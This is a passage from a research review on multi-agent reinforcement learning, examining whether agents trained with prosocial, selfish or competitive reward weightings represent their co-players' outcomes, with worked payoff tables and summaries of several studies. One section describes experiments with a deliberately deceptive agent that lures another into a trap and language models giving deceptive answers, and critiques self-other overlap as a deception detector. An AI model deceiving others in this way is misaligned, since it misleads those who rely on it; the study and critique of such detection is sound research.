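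Applying these definitions to the three matrix games of Madhushani and colleagues gives a result that does not favour the prosocial agent. The table shows the training reward from the agent's best move in a single encounter with a co-player that always cooperates or always defects.

| Game and orientation | Best policy | Training reward with a cooperator | Training reward with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
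| Prisoner's Dilemma, 0° | always defect | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 75° | always cooperate | 3.67 | 4.83 |
| Chicken, 0° | do the opposite | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Chicken, 75° | always cooperate | 3.67 | 5.35 |
| Stag Hunt, 0° | do the same | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Stag Hunt, 75° | do the same | 4.90 | 2.45 |

The critic has to tell the two co-players apart in all six cases, but the policy has to do so in only three. In Chicken, the selfish agent has to tell them apart, while the 75° agent does not because it cooperates with everyone. Even in those three cases, only the co-player's likely move matters to the policy. Agents often learn a model of others because the best action depends on what others do. But *Position* (2024), a paper on testing whether language models can reason about other minds, points out that an agent does not need such a model to have a policy.

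Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) establishes only that, under strong assumptions, a controller's policy is deterministic. The theorem is reputed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But the "model" is just the deterministic policy, which counts as one even if it assigns the same action to every state, as the policy of the 75° agent that always cooperates does.

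Agents can also learn to help without seeing whether their help reaches the other agent. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents a door each and a single key to share. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open, so whoever uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already held it. At first, agents trained with every algorithm tested won the larger reward less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their own door was open did not help. When the agents also received their own last action as an input, plain actor-critic agents did much better than chance, though their success varied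 widely.

The input that made the difference described only the agent's own behaviour, so the agents could plausibly have learned a habit such as "drop the key after using it". Malenfant and Richards did not examine the networks, so this is unproven. Their agents also received the larger reward themselves, so they were not altruists.

### An agent that has to cope with change

The strongest argument for an internal difference is that habits fail when circumstances change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, directly or indirectly. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can only keep control of an outcome despite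 disturbances if it allows for the outcome's causes, and then for the causes of those causes.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example of how choices can reveal such a model. An agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a variable that is either 0 or 1. In one setting, the variable is 0 with a probability of 70 percent. The researcher mixes this setting with another in which the variable is always 1. An optimal agent guesses 0 as long as the first setting makes up more than 5/7 of the mixture, because at 5/7 the probability that the variable is 0 is exactly one half (5/7 × 70 percent). A researcher who finds the point where the agent switches its guess can therefore calculate the 70 percent.

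The same reasoning applies to an agent that can take an apple or leave it. If it leaves the apple, its one co-player gets two apples with probability p and otherwise none. Under the weighted-sum rule, a 45° agent should leave the apple when p exceeds 50 percent, and a 60° agent when p exceeds 29 percent. If either agent chooses well at every value of p, its choices must depend on p, which is a fact about the co-player's outcome. A 0° agent takes the apple whatever p is. This difference is in the policy, so it is not merely a by-product of training the critic.

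The agents in Cleanup and Harvest do not meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and Everitt's proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes cleaning a river. Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction, but their method assumes that the agent has the optimal policy for every mixture of changes, and that its utility function and the relevant variables are known. SVO agents train under one set of rules, so a habit that works only under those rules does not reduce their reward in training. McKee and colleagues' altruists had fixed roles and could not even adjust to new partners.

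### Selfish and competitive agents track others too

A selfish agent's reward depends on other agents. In Cleanup, a co-player that walks to the river raises the number of apples the agent can expect. In Harvest, a co-player that walks towards the last apple in a patch lowers that number, and one with a fining beam can reduce the agent's reward by 50. An accurate critic for a selfish (0°) agent has to account for all of these effects. According to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), many learning methods treat every other agent as part of the environment. A network trained this way has no component reserved for co-players, but it still has to predict them.

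Theorems about capable agents point the same way. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps such as "reach this state, then that one". The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy then determines the probability P of every transition in its environment, with an error of at most

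√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 50 percent, sequences of up to 50 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11. If the co-players have stopped learning, their behaviour is part of the environment, so a general agent's policy would encode it whatever the agent's orientation. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents without these properties. This is closer to the SVO agents, which see only part of the map and choose actions with some randomness.

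Neither proof applies directly to the SVO agents, because each agent learns a single objective instead of many goals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode transition probabilities. They stress that their theorem proves the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

In principle, a selfish critic, unlike a prosocial one, needs to represent co-players' actions but not their rewards. If an apple disappears, a 0° agent loses the same amount whether a co-player ate it or it rotted, while a 45° agent loses less if a co-player ate it. In these games, though, a co-player is rewarded at the moment it visibly eats an apple. A probe could therefore read the co-player's reward from a selfish network that registers where the co-player has moved and which apple is gone.

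A robust agent may contain even more information. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model of an environment and work out the best policies for the other agents in it. As summarized here, the result does not require the robust agent to be prosocial.

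Competitive agents, like the competitor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, also depend on their co-players' payoffs. When the co-players can expect one more apple each, a 45° critic's value estimate should rise by 0.71 and a −45° critic's should fall by 0.71. Both estimates depend equally on the co-players' expected rewards. Researchers who compare 45° agents only with 0° agents could therefore mistake any dependence on others' rewards, friendly or hostile, for a prosocial orientation.

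### Representations that come from auxiliary losses

These networks also learn from a training signal other than reward. Both McKee and colleagues and Madhushani and colleagues added contrastive predictive coding, an auxiliary loss that trains the recurrent layer to distinguish what comes shortly after the present moment from what happens at other times. Information that helps with this task lowers the loss whether or not it affects any reward. Because co-players are visible, a network can do better at the task by encoding where they are and where they are heading. The loss takes the same form for 0° and 90° agents, so it pushes both to encode this information.

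Garcin and colleagues' experiments confirm that auxiliary losses alter what a representation contains, even when the reward for playing the game stays the same. When they trained the policy's representation to predict how the game would change, the representation carried more information about actions and less about value. A loss that spaced states according to differences in value mostly had the opposite effect.

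The auxiliary loss can affect comparisons between orientations even though it is the same at every angle, because agents with different orientations collect different data. An altruist that spends its time at the river sees few apples eaten, while a selfish agent in the orchard sees many and gets more practice at predicting when its co-players will eat. The selfish network could then end up with the better estimate of co-player outcomes for reasons unrelated to its preferences. To separate the effects of data and preferences, researchers need controls, such as showing all the networks the same recorded scenes.

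### One apple at five orientations

If prosocial, selfish and competitive networks may all contain co-player outcomes, the direction of the response could distinguish them better than its presence. Suppose there is one apple, worth 1, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of getting it. Otherwise it will go uneaten. Then a co-player appears unexpectedly and is certain to eat it. The agent loses half an apple in expectation and the co-player gains a whole one, so in a two-player game the weighted-sum value changes by

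−0.5 cos θ + sin θ

The first row of the table gives this change at five orientations, and the other rows vary the situation.

| Situation | −45° | 0° | 26.6° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player unexpected, two players | −1.06 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.35 | +1.00 |
| Co-player already had the other 50 percent chance | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Co-player unexpected, five players | −0.53 | −0.50 | −0.34 | −0.18 | +0.25 |
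| Agent had no chance of the apple, two players | −0.71 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.71 | +1.00 |

In the first situation, the sign of the critic's response separates the selfish and competitive agents from those at 45° and 90°. At 26.6° the loss and the gain cancel, so the critic does not respond. An observer might conclude that this agent is indifferent to who gets the apple, although it gives the co-player's reward half the weight of its own. Agents between 0° and 26.6° also give the co-player's reward some weight, but their critics' response is negative, like a selfish agent's.

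The angle at which the response disappears depends on the situation. It is 45° if the critic's estimate already included the co-player's even chance of getting the apple, and 63.4° with five players, because the rule then divides the co-player's apple by four. A 45° agent can therefore respond positively, negatively or not at all to the same visible event. The sign of the response matches the sign of the orientation only when the agent had no chance of getting the apple.

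The timing of the measurement also matters, because the critic predicts only future reward. The changes in the table apply when it becomes certain that the co-player will eat the apple. When the co-player eats it, the agent receives the sin θ part as training reward, and the critic's prediction falls by that amount. The prediction then differs from its starting level only by the agent's lost chance at the apple, −0.5 cos θ. A researcher who compared the critic's output before the co-player appeared with its output after the meal would find a fall of 0.35 at 45° and no change at 90°, and would miss the positive response in between.

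Under the target-angle rule, the sign of an agent's response to a co-player's apple depends on who has earned more. If a 45° agent is ahead of its co-players, an apple for one of them brings the reward angle closer to the target and reduces the penalty. If the agent is behind, the same apple increases the penalty. So a negative response could come from an agent that prefers equal rewards but has earned less than its co-players.

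A probe does not reveal the sign in any of these cases. A network could encode "the co-player will eat" as high activity in a group of units with a positive weight in the value readout, or as low activity with a negative weight, and its predictions would be identical. A probe fits its own weights, so it would succeed equally well on both networks, and on a competitive agent's network too. The sign appears only in how the information affects the critic's output or the choice of action. These two effects can also differ. For example, a 90° critic's prediction may jump when a co-player reaches an apple, while the policy does not change because there is no choice to make at that moment.

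## Agents built to estimate others' outcomes

With ordinary training, an agent's network may or may not learn to estimate how its co-players are doing. Some researchers have instead built such an estimate into the agent. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tests this idea in the most detail. Its agents never receive one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same predictor to what happens to the others.

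### From an agent's own reward to a co-player's

During training, each agent receives a record of every agent's transitions. A transition consists of an observation, an action and the next observation. The agent also receives its own rewards, but nobody else's. It uses this record in four steps:

1. It trains a reward model on its own transitions to predict the reward that followed each one.
2. It runs the model on a co-player's transition. If the co-player has just moved onto an apple, the model outputs about 1, because the agent itself earned 1 for similar moves.
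3. It adds the output to a running sum for that co-player.
4. It enters the running sums into a social term. The researchers tested benevolence (a weight times the co-players' average), the SVO term described earlier, and inequity aversion.

The method requires that each observation is centred on the agent that makes it and that all agents get the same reward for the same event. An agent that only cleans could lose the ability to recognise an apple reward, so each agent keeps retraining its model on up to 2,048 stored transitions in which it gained or lost reward. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

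Running sums leave out future rewards, which makes cleaners seem badly off. An optional look-ahead corrects for this. The agent runs its own critic on the co-player's next observation to estimate the reward the agent itself could expect from that position, then adds the estimate to the running sum.

### Changing the reward or changing the policy update

One version adds the social term to the training reward. The critic then has to predict the sum, so an accurate critic's output varies with the co-players' estimated outcomes, as it does under the weighted-sum rule.

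The other version changes only the score that sets how strongly the learning algorithm reinforces an action. This score measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. The agent calculates one for itself and one for each co-player. Suppose the critic outputs 5 for a co-player's old observation and 6 for its new one, and the reward model outputs 1 for an apple the co-player ate in between. Ignoring discounting and later steps, the co-player's score is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. A benevolent agent puts all the scores on a common scale and adds a multiple of the co-players' average to its own. Because the scores also include later steps, the update reinforces cleaning when the co-players go on to do better than the critic predicted.

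The critic still predicts only the agent's own reward, so the previous section's argument, which depends on what the critic has to predict, does not apply here. An agent can learn to be benevolent without its critic having to predict anyone else's outcome.

### Estimates compared with true rewards

The researchers tested both versions in three games. In Escape Room, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. If at least three pull the lever in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing at it gets a reward of 10. Each pull reduces that agent's reward by 1, so the best possible total is 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. The other games are a five-player Clean Up and an open-map Harvest with seven players.

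The table gives average collective returns over eight training runs. The agents in the "true rewards" column had the same kinds of social term but received their co-players' actual rewards.

| Game | Social term | True rewards | Estimates in the reward | Estimates in the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | Benevolence | 17.0 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| Escape Room | SVO | 14.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
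| Escape Room | Inequity aversion | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean Up | Benevolence | 1,530 | 1,512 | 1,286 |
| Clean Up | SVO | 1,405 | 1,357 | 1,205 |
| Clean Up | Inequity aversion | 964 | 1,353 | 590 |
| Harvest | Benevolence | 657 | −1,604 | 416 |
| Harvest | SVO | 744 | 280 | 213 |
| Harvest | Inequity aversion | −1,935 | 271 | 212 |

In the "estimates in the reward" column, only the inequity-averse agents had the look-ahead. Agents with no social term earned −0.3 in Escape Room, 248 in Clean Up and 211 in Harvest. The large negative returns in Harvest come from agents firing beams at one another.

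In Escape Room and Clean Up, the best agents that estimated others' rewards did about as well as the best agents given the true rewards. Inequity aversion worked better as part of the reward than as part of the policy update. In the reward, it penalizes the agent for being ahead of others, while in the policy update, being ahead only changes how much weight each score gets.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents earned more with estimates of others' rewards than with the true rewards. This comparison favours the estimates, because only the agents using them had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return. Without it, an agent that dislikes being ahead stops eating when it compares itself with a cleaner.

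The same agents also shared their rewards most evenly. Their poorest agent earned 252, close to the group's average of 271. With benevolence, the poorest agent earned nothing when the agents had either true rewards or estimates in the reward, and 83 when the estimates were in the policy update. The more even division therefore depended on how the agents used the estimates, as well as on having them.

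The evidence from Harvest is weaker. A control whose social term counted only the agent's own reward earned 302. Among the agents with estimates, only those with benevolence in the policy update earned more than this control, and the 95 percent intervals of the two results overlap.

### Where the estimates were poor

An agent can recognise in others only the rewards it has received itself. In Escape Room, agents that never get through the door have no example of the reward for escaping, so their models output nothing when a co-player gets through. According to the paper, this is why benevolence and SVO failed when the estimates were part of the reward. With the look-ahead, SVO reached about half the best possible total, because the critic could distinguish positions before the reward model had any rewards to learn from.

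In Harvest, the reward model was a small addition to the policy network that used image features the network had learned for other purposes, after a separate network had been slow to learn from the few rewarded transitions. The beam made rewards even harder to learn. The model is trained to reduce squared error, so predicting 0 for a beam hit worth −50 gives an error of 2,500, while predicting 0 for an apple worth 1 gives an error of 1. Fitting the rare hits can therefore take priority over recognising apples. The researchers consider the weak estimates a likely reason for the low returns in Harvest, but they did not test a better model.

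Accurate estimates of current reward do not guarantee accurate estimates of future reward. When each agent saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, the estimates still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99. But in Clean Up, inequity-averse agents using these estimates earned nothing with the look-ahead unless they had a memory, and 111 without the look-ahead. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it. The look-ahead failed because the critic had to estimate a co-player's future reward from a window showing an unfamiliar part of the map. Agents with benevolence in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples, and 1,725 when they had a memory.

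### When agents value apples differently

When all agents get the same rewards for the same events, a co-player's reward equals the reward the agent would get in the co-player's place. The researchers made the two differ by giving two of the five Clean Up agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. The model of an agent that gets 1 point per apple then outputs 1 when a co-player earns 2 for an apple, and the model of an agent that gets 2 points outputs 2 when a co-player earns 1.

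Under the weighted-sum rule, such errors would change an agent's effective orientation. An ordinary 45° agent would count a high-value co-player's reward at half its true size, so it would act toward that co-player like a 26.6° agent with accurate information. A high-value 45° agent would act toward an ordinary co-player like a 63.4° agent with accurate information. The two agents would therefore make different sacrifices for each other despite having the same assigned orientation.

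The errors did not prevent cooperation. With each social term, agents that estimated others' rewards had a similar collective return to agents given the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more: 101 instead of 1 with benevolence, 121 instead of 16 with SVO, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion.

Under inequity aversion, the agents that estimated others' rewards ate nearly equal numbers of apples. Each agent values everyone's apples at its own rate, so its estimates of everyone's rewards are equal when all agents eat the same number. The high-value agents therefore received about twice the reward of the others. For an inequity-averse agent with access to true rewards, the rewards would be equal only if the high-value agents ate half as many apples as the rest.

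However, the agents with true rewards did not divide apples this way either. In every group, high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others. The researchers had kept the settings they chose for agents with equal values, which did not include a strong penalty for being ahead. The test therefore shows that agents can cooperate while misjudging one another's rewards, but not whether the misjudgement would harm agents that otherwise respond to differences in value.

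### What the policy has when it acts

These agents use the estimates only during training. Each policy acts only on its own observation, so deleting the reward model after training would not change the agent's behavior. The reward model also learns from transitions recorded from the co-player's position, which can include parts of the map that the acting agent cannot see.

Some Escape Room agents kept a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes and discounted their own gains when they had been ahead. This record led them to share the penalty for pulling the lever, which otherwise fell on the same agents every time. They still earned only 69 to 80 percent of the best possible total because the wrong number of agents often pulled at once. In one control, the policy also received a measure, derived from the estimates, of how far ahead or behind its agent was. This made almost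 no difference. With five agents, the return was 13.52 without this input and 13.53 with it, and the agents still had no way to agree on who should pull.

In other tasks, seeing another agent's condition does help, but only if the agent is also motivated to improve it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests these two factors separately. One agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat or pass food to a partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 percent chance of falling to low at each step. Training rewards the agent with the food for reducing its "drive", a number that is 2.94 higher when its energy is low than when it is high.

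An agent that could see its partner's energy but whose drive depended only on its own energy rarely passed food. An agent whose drive also included half of its partner's drive often passed food, even though it could not see whether the partner needed it. An agent with both this shared drive and a view of its partner's energy passed food mainly when that energy was low.

The payoffs explain this selectivity. Feeding a partner with low energy reduces the agent's combined drive by 1.47, while giving up its own meal raises it by 0.29 on average if its own energy is high. If the partner's energy is already high, feeding it reduces the drive by only 0.15 on average, so the agent does better by eating. In this game, concern for the partner was enough to make the agent help, but its policy needed information about the partner to help at the right time.

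### Earlier and related designs

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) had an agent use its own network to infer a co-player's goal. The network takes in the state of the game, the agent's goal and a guess at the co-player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the network from the co-player's position and adjusts the guess until the network would probably choose the action the co-player just took. The agent then feeds the new guess into its policy as it acts.

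The agents guess their co-player's goal, such as which recipe it is trying to make, and not how much reward it is getting. The guess was correct in about 60 to 80 percent of episodes. The method also helps agents compete. In a game where two agents needed the same scarce ingredients, agents with the method won about 75 to 80 percent of games against agents without it.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimates the value of another agent's situation using the learning agent's own Q-function, which predicts the return from each action in a given state. During training, the program builds an imaginary state in which the two agents have swapped places, and takes the highest Q-value there as the other agent's value. It then trains a second Q-function on a weighted average of this value and the learning agent's own.

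In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. The more weight the robot gave its own outcomes, the more often it harmed the cat and the longer it survived, because the cat was the only danger in the room. In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. They shared the batteries most equally when the robot gave its own outcomes and the human's the same weight.

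The swap happens only in training, but the second Q-function chooses the actions, so the combined value is still used afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand, and it worked even when the other agent was out of sight. The estimate was the return a trained robot could get from the position of the cat or the human. Both moved at random, so the estimate could be much higher than the return they would get themselves.

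Later designs changed how the agent obtains or uses the other agent's value. In *EMOTE* (2023), the agent infers the other agent's rewards from that agent's behaviour, then learns from a weighted sum of those rewards and its own. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, the agent predicts how its co-player will respond to each possible action, then estimates the co-player's value by swapping the two players' actions in its own Q-function.

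The agent learns a cooperative policy by adding the exchanged value and an adversarial policy by subtracting it, so the same estimate can serve opposite orientations. Adding or subtracting the other player's payoff changed the best move in the first Prisoner's Dilemma above in the same way. During play, the agent switches between the two policies depending on how cooperative its co-player has been.

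Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, used a different method, RESVO, to build SVO into their agents. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give to every other agent. The shares an agent receives form its role embedding, a list of numbers that its policy takes as input while it acts. In their example, an agent receives 0.6 of its own reward and 0.2 of each of two co-players' rewards, which is equivalent, apart from overall scale, to a weighted-sum orientation of 33.7°.

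The role embedding describes how much each player's reward counts for the agent. It does not estimate how much the co-players earn, since the shares could be the same whether they earn 0 or 100. It can also differ from the agent's behavioural orientation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents almost stopped sharing rewards once they had learned to cooperate, so their embeddings looked individualistic while they continued to cooperate.

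In ten-player Cleanup, RESVO agents earned about twice as much as agents trained with an earlier method, in which agents learn to reward one another. RESVO also requires the researcher to choose the number of roles. The Cleanup agents did well with 2, 3 or 4 roles, but much worse when the number was far too low or too high.

### Agents without a built-in estimate

These systems show that agents can cooperate by using estimates of one another's outcomes. Because the researchers added the models and calculations that produce these estimates, the results leave open whether ordinary training would produce them. The comparison agents in the study by Raileanu and colleagues, which lacked these additions, offer some evidence on this question.

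In one of their games, two agents share a reward that depends on the colours of the coins they collect. Each agent has a goal colour that the other cannot see. The reward is the square of the number of coins in one agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in a third colour. Collecting four coins in each goal colour earns 32, but collecting four of the third colour as well reduces this to 16. Even an agent that cares only about its own reward therefore benefits from knowing its partner's colour.

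Agents that were told their partner's colour collected as many coins in that colour as in their own. Agents with neither this information nor a built-in model of the partner's goal collected the partner's colour no more often than the useless third colour. The same was true of agents with extra training to predict the partner's next action, although they predicted it correctly about half the time.

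Ordinary training thus failed to give these agents a usable estimate of their partner's goal, even though having one would have raised their reward. Each agent had only ten moves per episode, so a longer game might have produced a different result. Raileanu and colleagues also judged the agents by the coins they collected, so the networks may have contained some information about the partner's colour that the policy did not use.

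## Comparing the networks of agents trained under different incentives

Three studies from 2024 to 2026 recorded both the agents' behaviour and the activity inside their trained networks. The agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of other agents' goals or rewards. None had an SVO angle, but each study compared agents whose reward depended on another agent with agents whose reward did not, so the results show how that dependence changes a network.

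### An honest agent and a deceptive agent

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) define self-other overlap as the similarity between a model's internal activity when it processes information about itself and when it processes similar information about others. They expected deceptive agents to have less overlap. Most of their experiments used language models and pairs of prompts, one in which "you" plan to steal something and one in which Bob does. Training that made a model's activity more alike on such pairs reduced deceptive answers in a test scenario from 73.6 to 17.3 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 100 to 2.7 percent in a 78-billion-parameter model.

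The reinforcement learning experiment used a game with a blue agent, a red agent and two landmarks. One landmark is the goal, and the other is a fake that traps the red agent. Both agents earn reward for approaching the goal, but only the blue agent can tell the landmarks apart, so the red agent follows the blue agent. Each agent sees the other's position only when the two are close enough.

Carauleanu and colleagues trained two versions of the blue agent for 40,000 episodes each. The honest version earned reward for being near the goal and went straight there. The deceptive version earned reward when the red agent was close to the fake landmark, so it led the red agent there before going to the goal.

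To measure overlap, the researchers took an observation in which the red agent was out of range and recorded the activity of the blue agent's 128 hidden units. They then edited the observation to put the red agent in range and ran the network again. The overlap is the negative of the mean squared difference between the two recordings. It is 0, the highest possible value, when the edit doesn't change the hidden units' activity, and a large negative number when the activity changes a lot.

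Both inputs are observations from the blue agent's own position. Unlike Empathic Deep Q-Learning, this comparison involves no imaginary swap in which the other agent takes the blue agent's place. So in this game, "self-other overlap" measures how little the network reacts to the red agent's presence. The honest agent gains nothing by reacting, while the deceptive agent has to change course when it has a follower.

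Carauleanu and colleagues averaged the overlap over many episodes and used the average to classify an agent as honest or deceptive.

| Episodes per random seed | Accuracy | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 94% (standard deviation 8) | 10 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 100% | 10 |
| 2,000 to 2,500 | 100% | 1,500 |

These percentages appear to come from just two trained networks, one honest and one deceptive. The researchers report that their two baseline agents took 80 minutes each to train. Training a new pair for each of the 1,500 seeds would have taken about 167 days of computing. The seeds therefore probably set the conditions of the test episodes, and the accuracy measures how reliably a sample of episodes distinguishes these two networks.

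With enough episodes, the same method could distinguish two honest networks that started from different random weights, because their average overlap would rarely be exactly equal. If reward had no effect on overlap, one honest and one deceptive network would still fall in the predicted order half the time. With four of each, the chance of every honest network scoring higher than every deceptive one would be 1 in 70.

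The score also depends on how large a network's activations are. If you double the weights and biases that feed the first hidden layer of this kind of network, and halve the weights from that layer to the next, every action stays the same, but the first layer's squared differences become four times as large. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different scores, although Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that overlap could be a hard-to-fake sign of deception.

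### Training away the reaction

The researchers then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with an additional loss:

L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

MSE is mean squared error. A_self is the hidden activity when the red agent is out of range, and A_other is the hidden activity when it is in range. The second term compares the velocity the network now chooses with the velocity the original deceptive agent would choose from the same observation. The game's reward still favoured deception.

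To compare behaviour, Carauleanu and colleagues counted an action as deceptive if the blue agent moved towards the fake landmark faster than a threshold while the red agent was in range and the two landmarks lay in clearly different directions. They repeated the count for a grid of thresholds, using eight random seeds. For most thresholds, the retrained agent took fewer deceptive actions than the original deceptive agent, and its overall pattern was close to the honest agent's.

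The loss can produce this result without making the agent care about the red agent. The network computes the agent's velocity from its hidden activity, so if that activity is the same with and without the red agent in range, the velocity is the same too. The second term appears to apply to observations in which the red agent is out of range. The original agent then has nobody to mislead and presumably heads for the goal. An agent whose network satisfies both terms would therefore head for the goal whether or not the red agent is following, as the honest agent does.

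The experiment is good evidence that this agent's deception depended on its reaction to the red agent. But the same training would probably damage any behaviour that depends on such a reaction, including helpful behaviour. Carauleanu and colleagues included the velocity term to preserve useful distinctions between self and other, but if the term covers only observations without the red agent, it cannot preserve a useful response to that agent. Their language models kept at least some of these distinctions, since their answers about where Bob believed an object to be were still correct in 95 to 100 percent of tests after training.

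### Before and after reward required coordination

Waiting for a partner is one helpful behaviour that requires reacting to another agent. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained ten pairs of artificial agents on a version of a task they had also given to mice. Each agent moves around its own half of an eight-by-eight grid, and each half contains a "nose-poke" square and a "water" square. These squares move after each successful trial. Each agent observes both agents' positions, both nose-poke squares and its own water square.

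Training had two phases of 16 million steps each. In the first, an agent received a reward of 4 for visiting its nose-poke square and then its water square, whatever its partner did. In the second, it received the 4 only if both agents poked within two steps of each other, and it lost 0.5 when either poked alone. All other steps carried a penalty of 0.1. After the second phase, agents paused or moved back when their partner was still far from its nose-poke square.

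Each agent had its own recurrent network with 256 units, and its policy and critic both read directly from those units. Jiang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the units' activity from both agents' positions, to measure how much of the activity reflected each one. They then shifted one agent's positions in time, so that the positions no longer matched the activity, and measured how much worse the regression became. This drop is that agent's unique variance, the part of the activity that its position explains and the other agent's position does not.

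In the 20 agents, the unique variance for the partner rose after the coordination phase, and the unique variance for the agent itself fell (P < 0.001 for both). More units followed the partner's distance from its nose-poke square, and more also followed the agent's own distance, which seems to conflict with the fall in unique variance for self. This is probably because coordinated agents approach their squares together, so each agent's position partly predicts the other's, and unique variance excludes this shared part. The same effect should have lowered the unique variance for the partner, which makes its increase more notable.

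This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two networks, although the two members of a pair learned together and so are not fully independent. All the agents also went through the phases in the same order, so the networks recorded after the second phase had trained for twice as long. A control group that spent both phases poking independently would show how much of the change comes from practice alone.

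Other results make it unlikely that practice explains the whole change. When Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's position from the input, agents completed far fewer correct trials in the coordination task but performed the same in the independent task. Agents that never saw their partner during training learned to collect water alone but did not learn to coordinate. The other agents had the partner's position in their input from the start and began to rely on it when their reward depended on it.

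### When the critic responds to a partner's poke

The critic's output changed in a similar way. In both phases, it rose before and during the agent's own poke. When the partner poked, it stayed flat after the first, independent phase but rose clearly after the second, though only when the agent was one or two steps from its own nose-poke square. At three or more steps, it was indistinguishable from the output after the independent phase.

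The reward rule explains this pattern, because an agent one or two steps away can still poke in time to earn the reward, while one farther away usually cannot. The critic therefore responded to the partner's poke when that poke made the agent's own reward likely, as an accurate critic for a selfish agent should.

This task also could not reveal an agent's concern for its partner's reward, because both agents earn almost the same amount in the coordination phase. Under the weighted-sum rule, a 45° agent's training reward would be close to a fixed multiple of a 0° agent's, so its critic would respond to the partner's poke at the same moments as a 0° agent's.

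UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes the work as part of a research programme on prosocial behaviour. For the artificial agents, "prosocial" can describe only the outcome, because each agent learned to maximise its own reward.

### Removing "hold" and "proceed" units

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the agents used this information when choosing actions. They identified "hold" units, which were most active when the agent was near its nose-poke square and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units, which were most active when both agents were close. They ranked the units in each group by how strongly they showed that group's pattern, then set the activity of the highest-ranked ones to zero.

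Removing either the hold units or the proceed units led to fewer correct trials. Without proceed units, agents poked 73 percent less often, and the number of lone pokes did not rise. Without hold units, they poked about as often as before but made more lone pokes. Removing random units had little effect, whether they matched the hold or proceed units in number or in variance.

Removing the hold units gives better evidence that the policy uses the partner's position, because agents without them still reached the nose-poke square but were worse at waiting for the right moment. The 73 percent fall after removing the proceed units is harder to interpret. Those units also track the agent's own approach to its square, so removing them could disrupt poking in general. If it does, removing them should also reduce pokes when the same agents perform the independent task.

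The design of a network can affect how it separates information about a partner. *Learning to work with others*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes agents with two attention heads, which select the parts of an observation that a network uses. Without being told to, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the rest of the environment. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single head or a standard image-processing network. A difference between two networks could therefore come from their architecture, so a comparison of incentives needs to keep the architecture fixed.

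### Shared activity in a chaser and an explorer

*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose interests conflict. An explorer and a chaser move around a ten-by-ten grid, and each sees the other only within a seven-by-seven window. The explorer earns reward for visiting new squares. The chaser can too, but its main task is to block the explorer by colliding with it. Explorers earned less reward as chasers improved.

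The researchers trained ten such pairs of agents, which they call social, and ten non-social pairs. The non-social agents earned reward for visiting new squares but not for colliding, and they did not see each other. All the agents had recurrent networks with 256 units and trained for 80 million steps. After training, social chasers followed their explorers, while non-social chasers collided with theirs about as often as untrained agents did.

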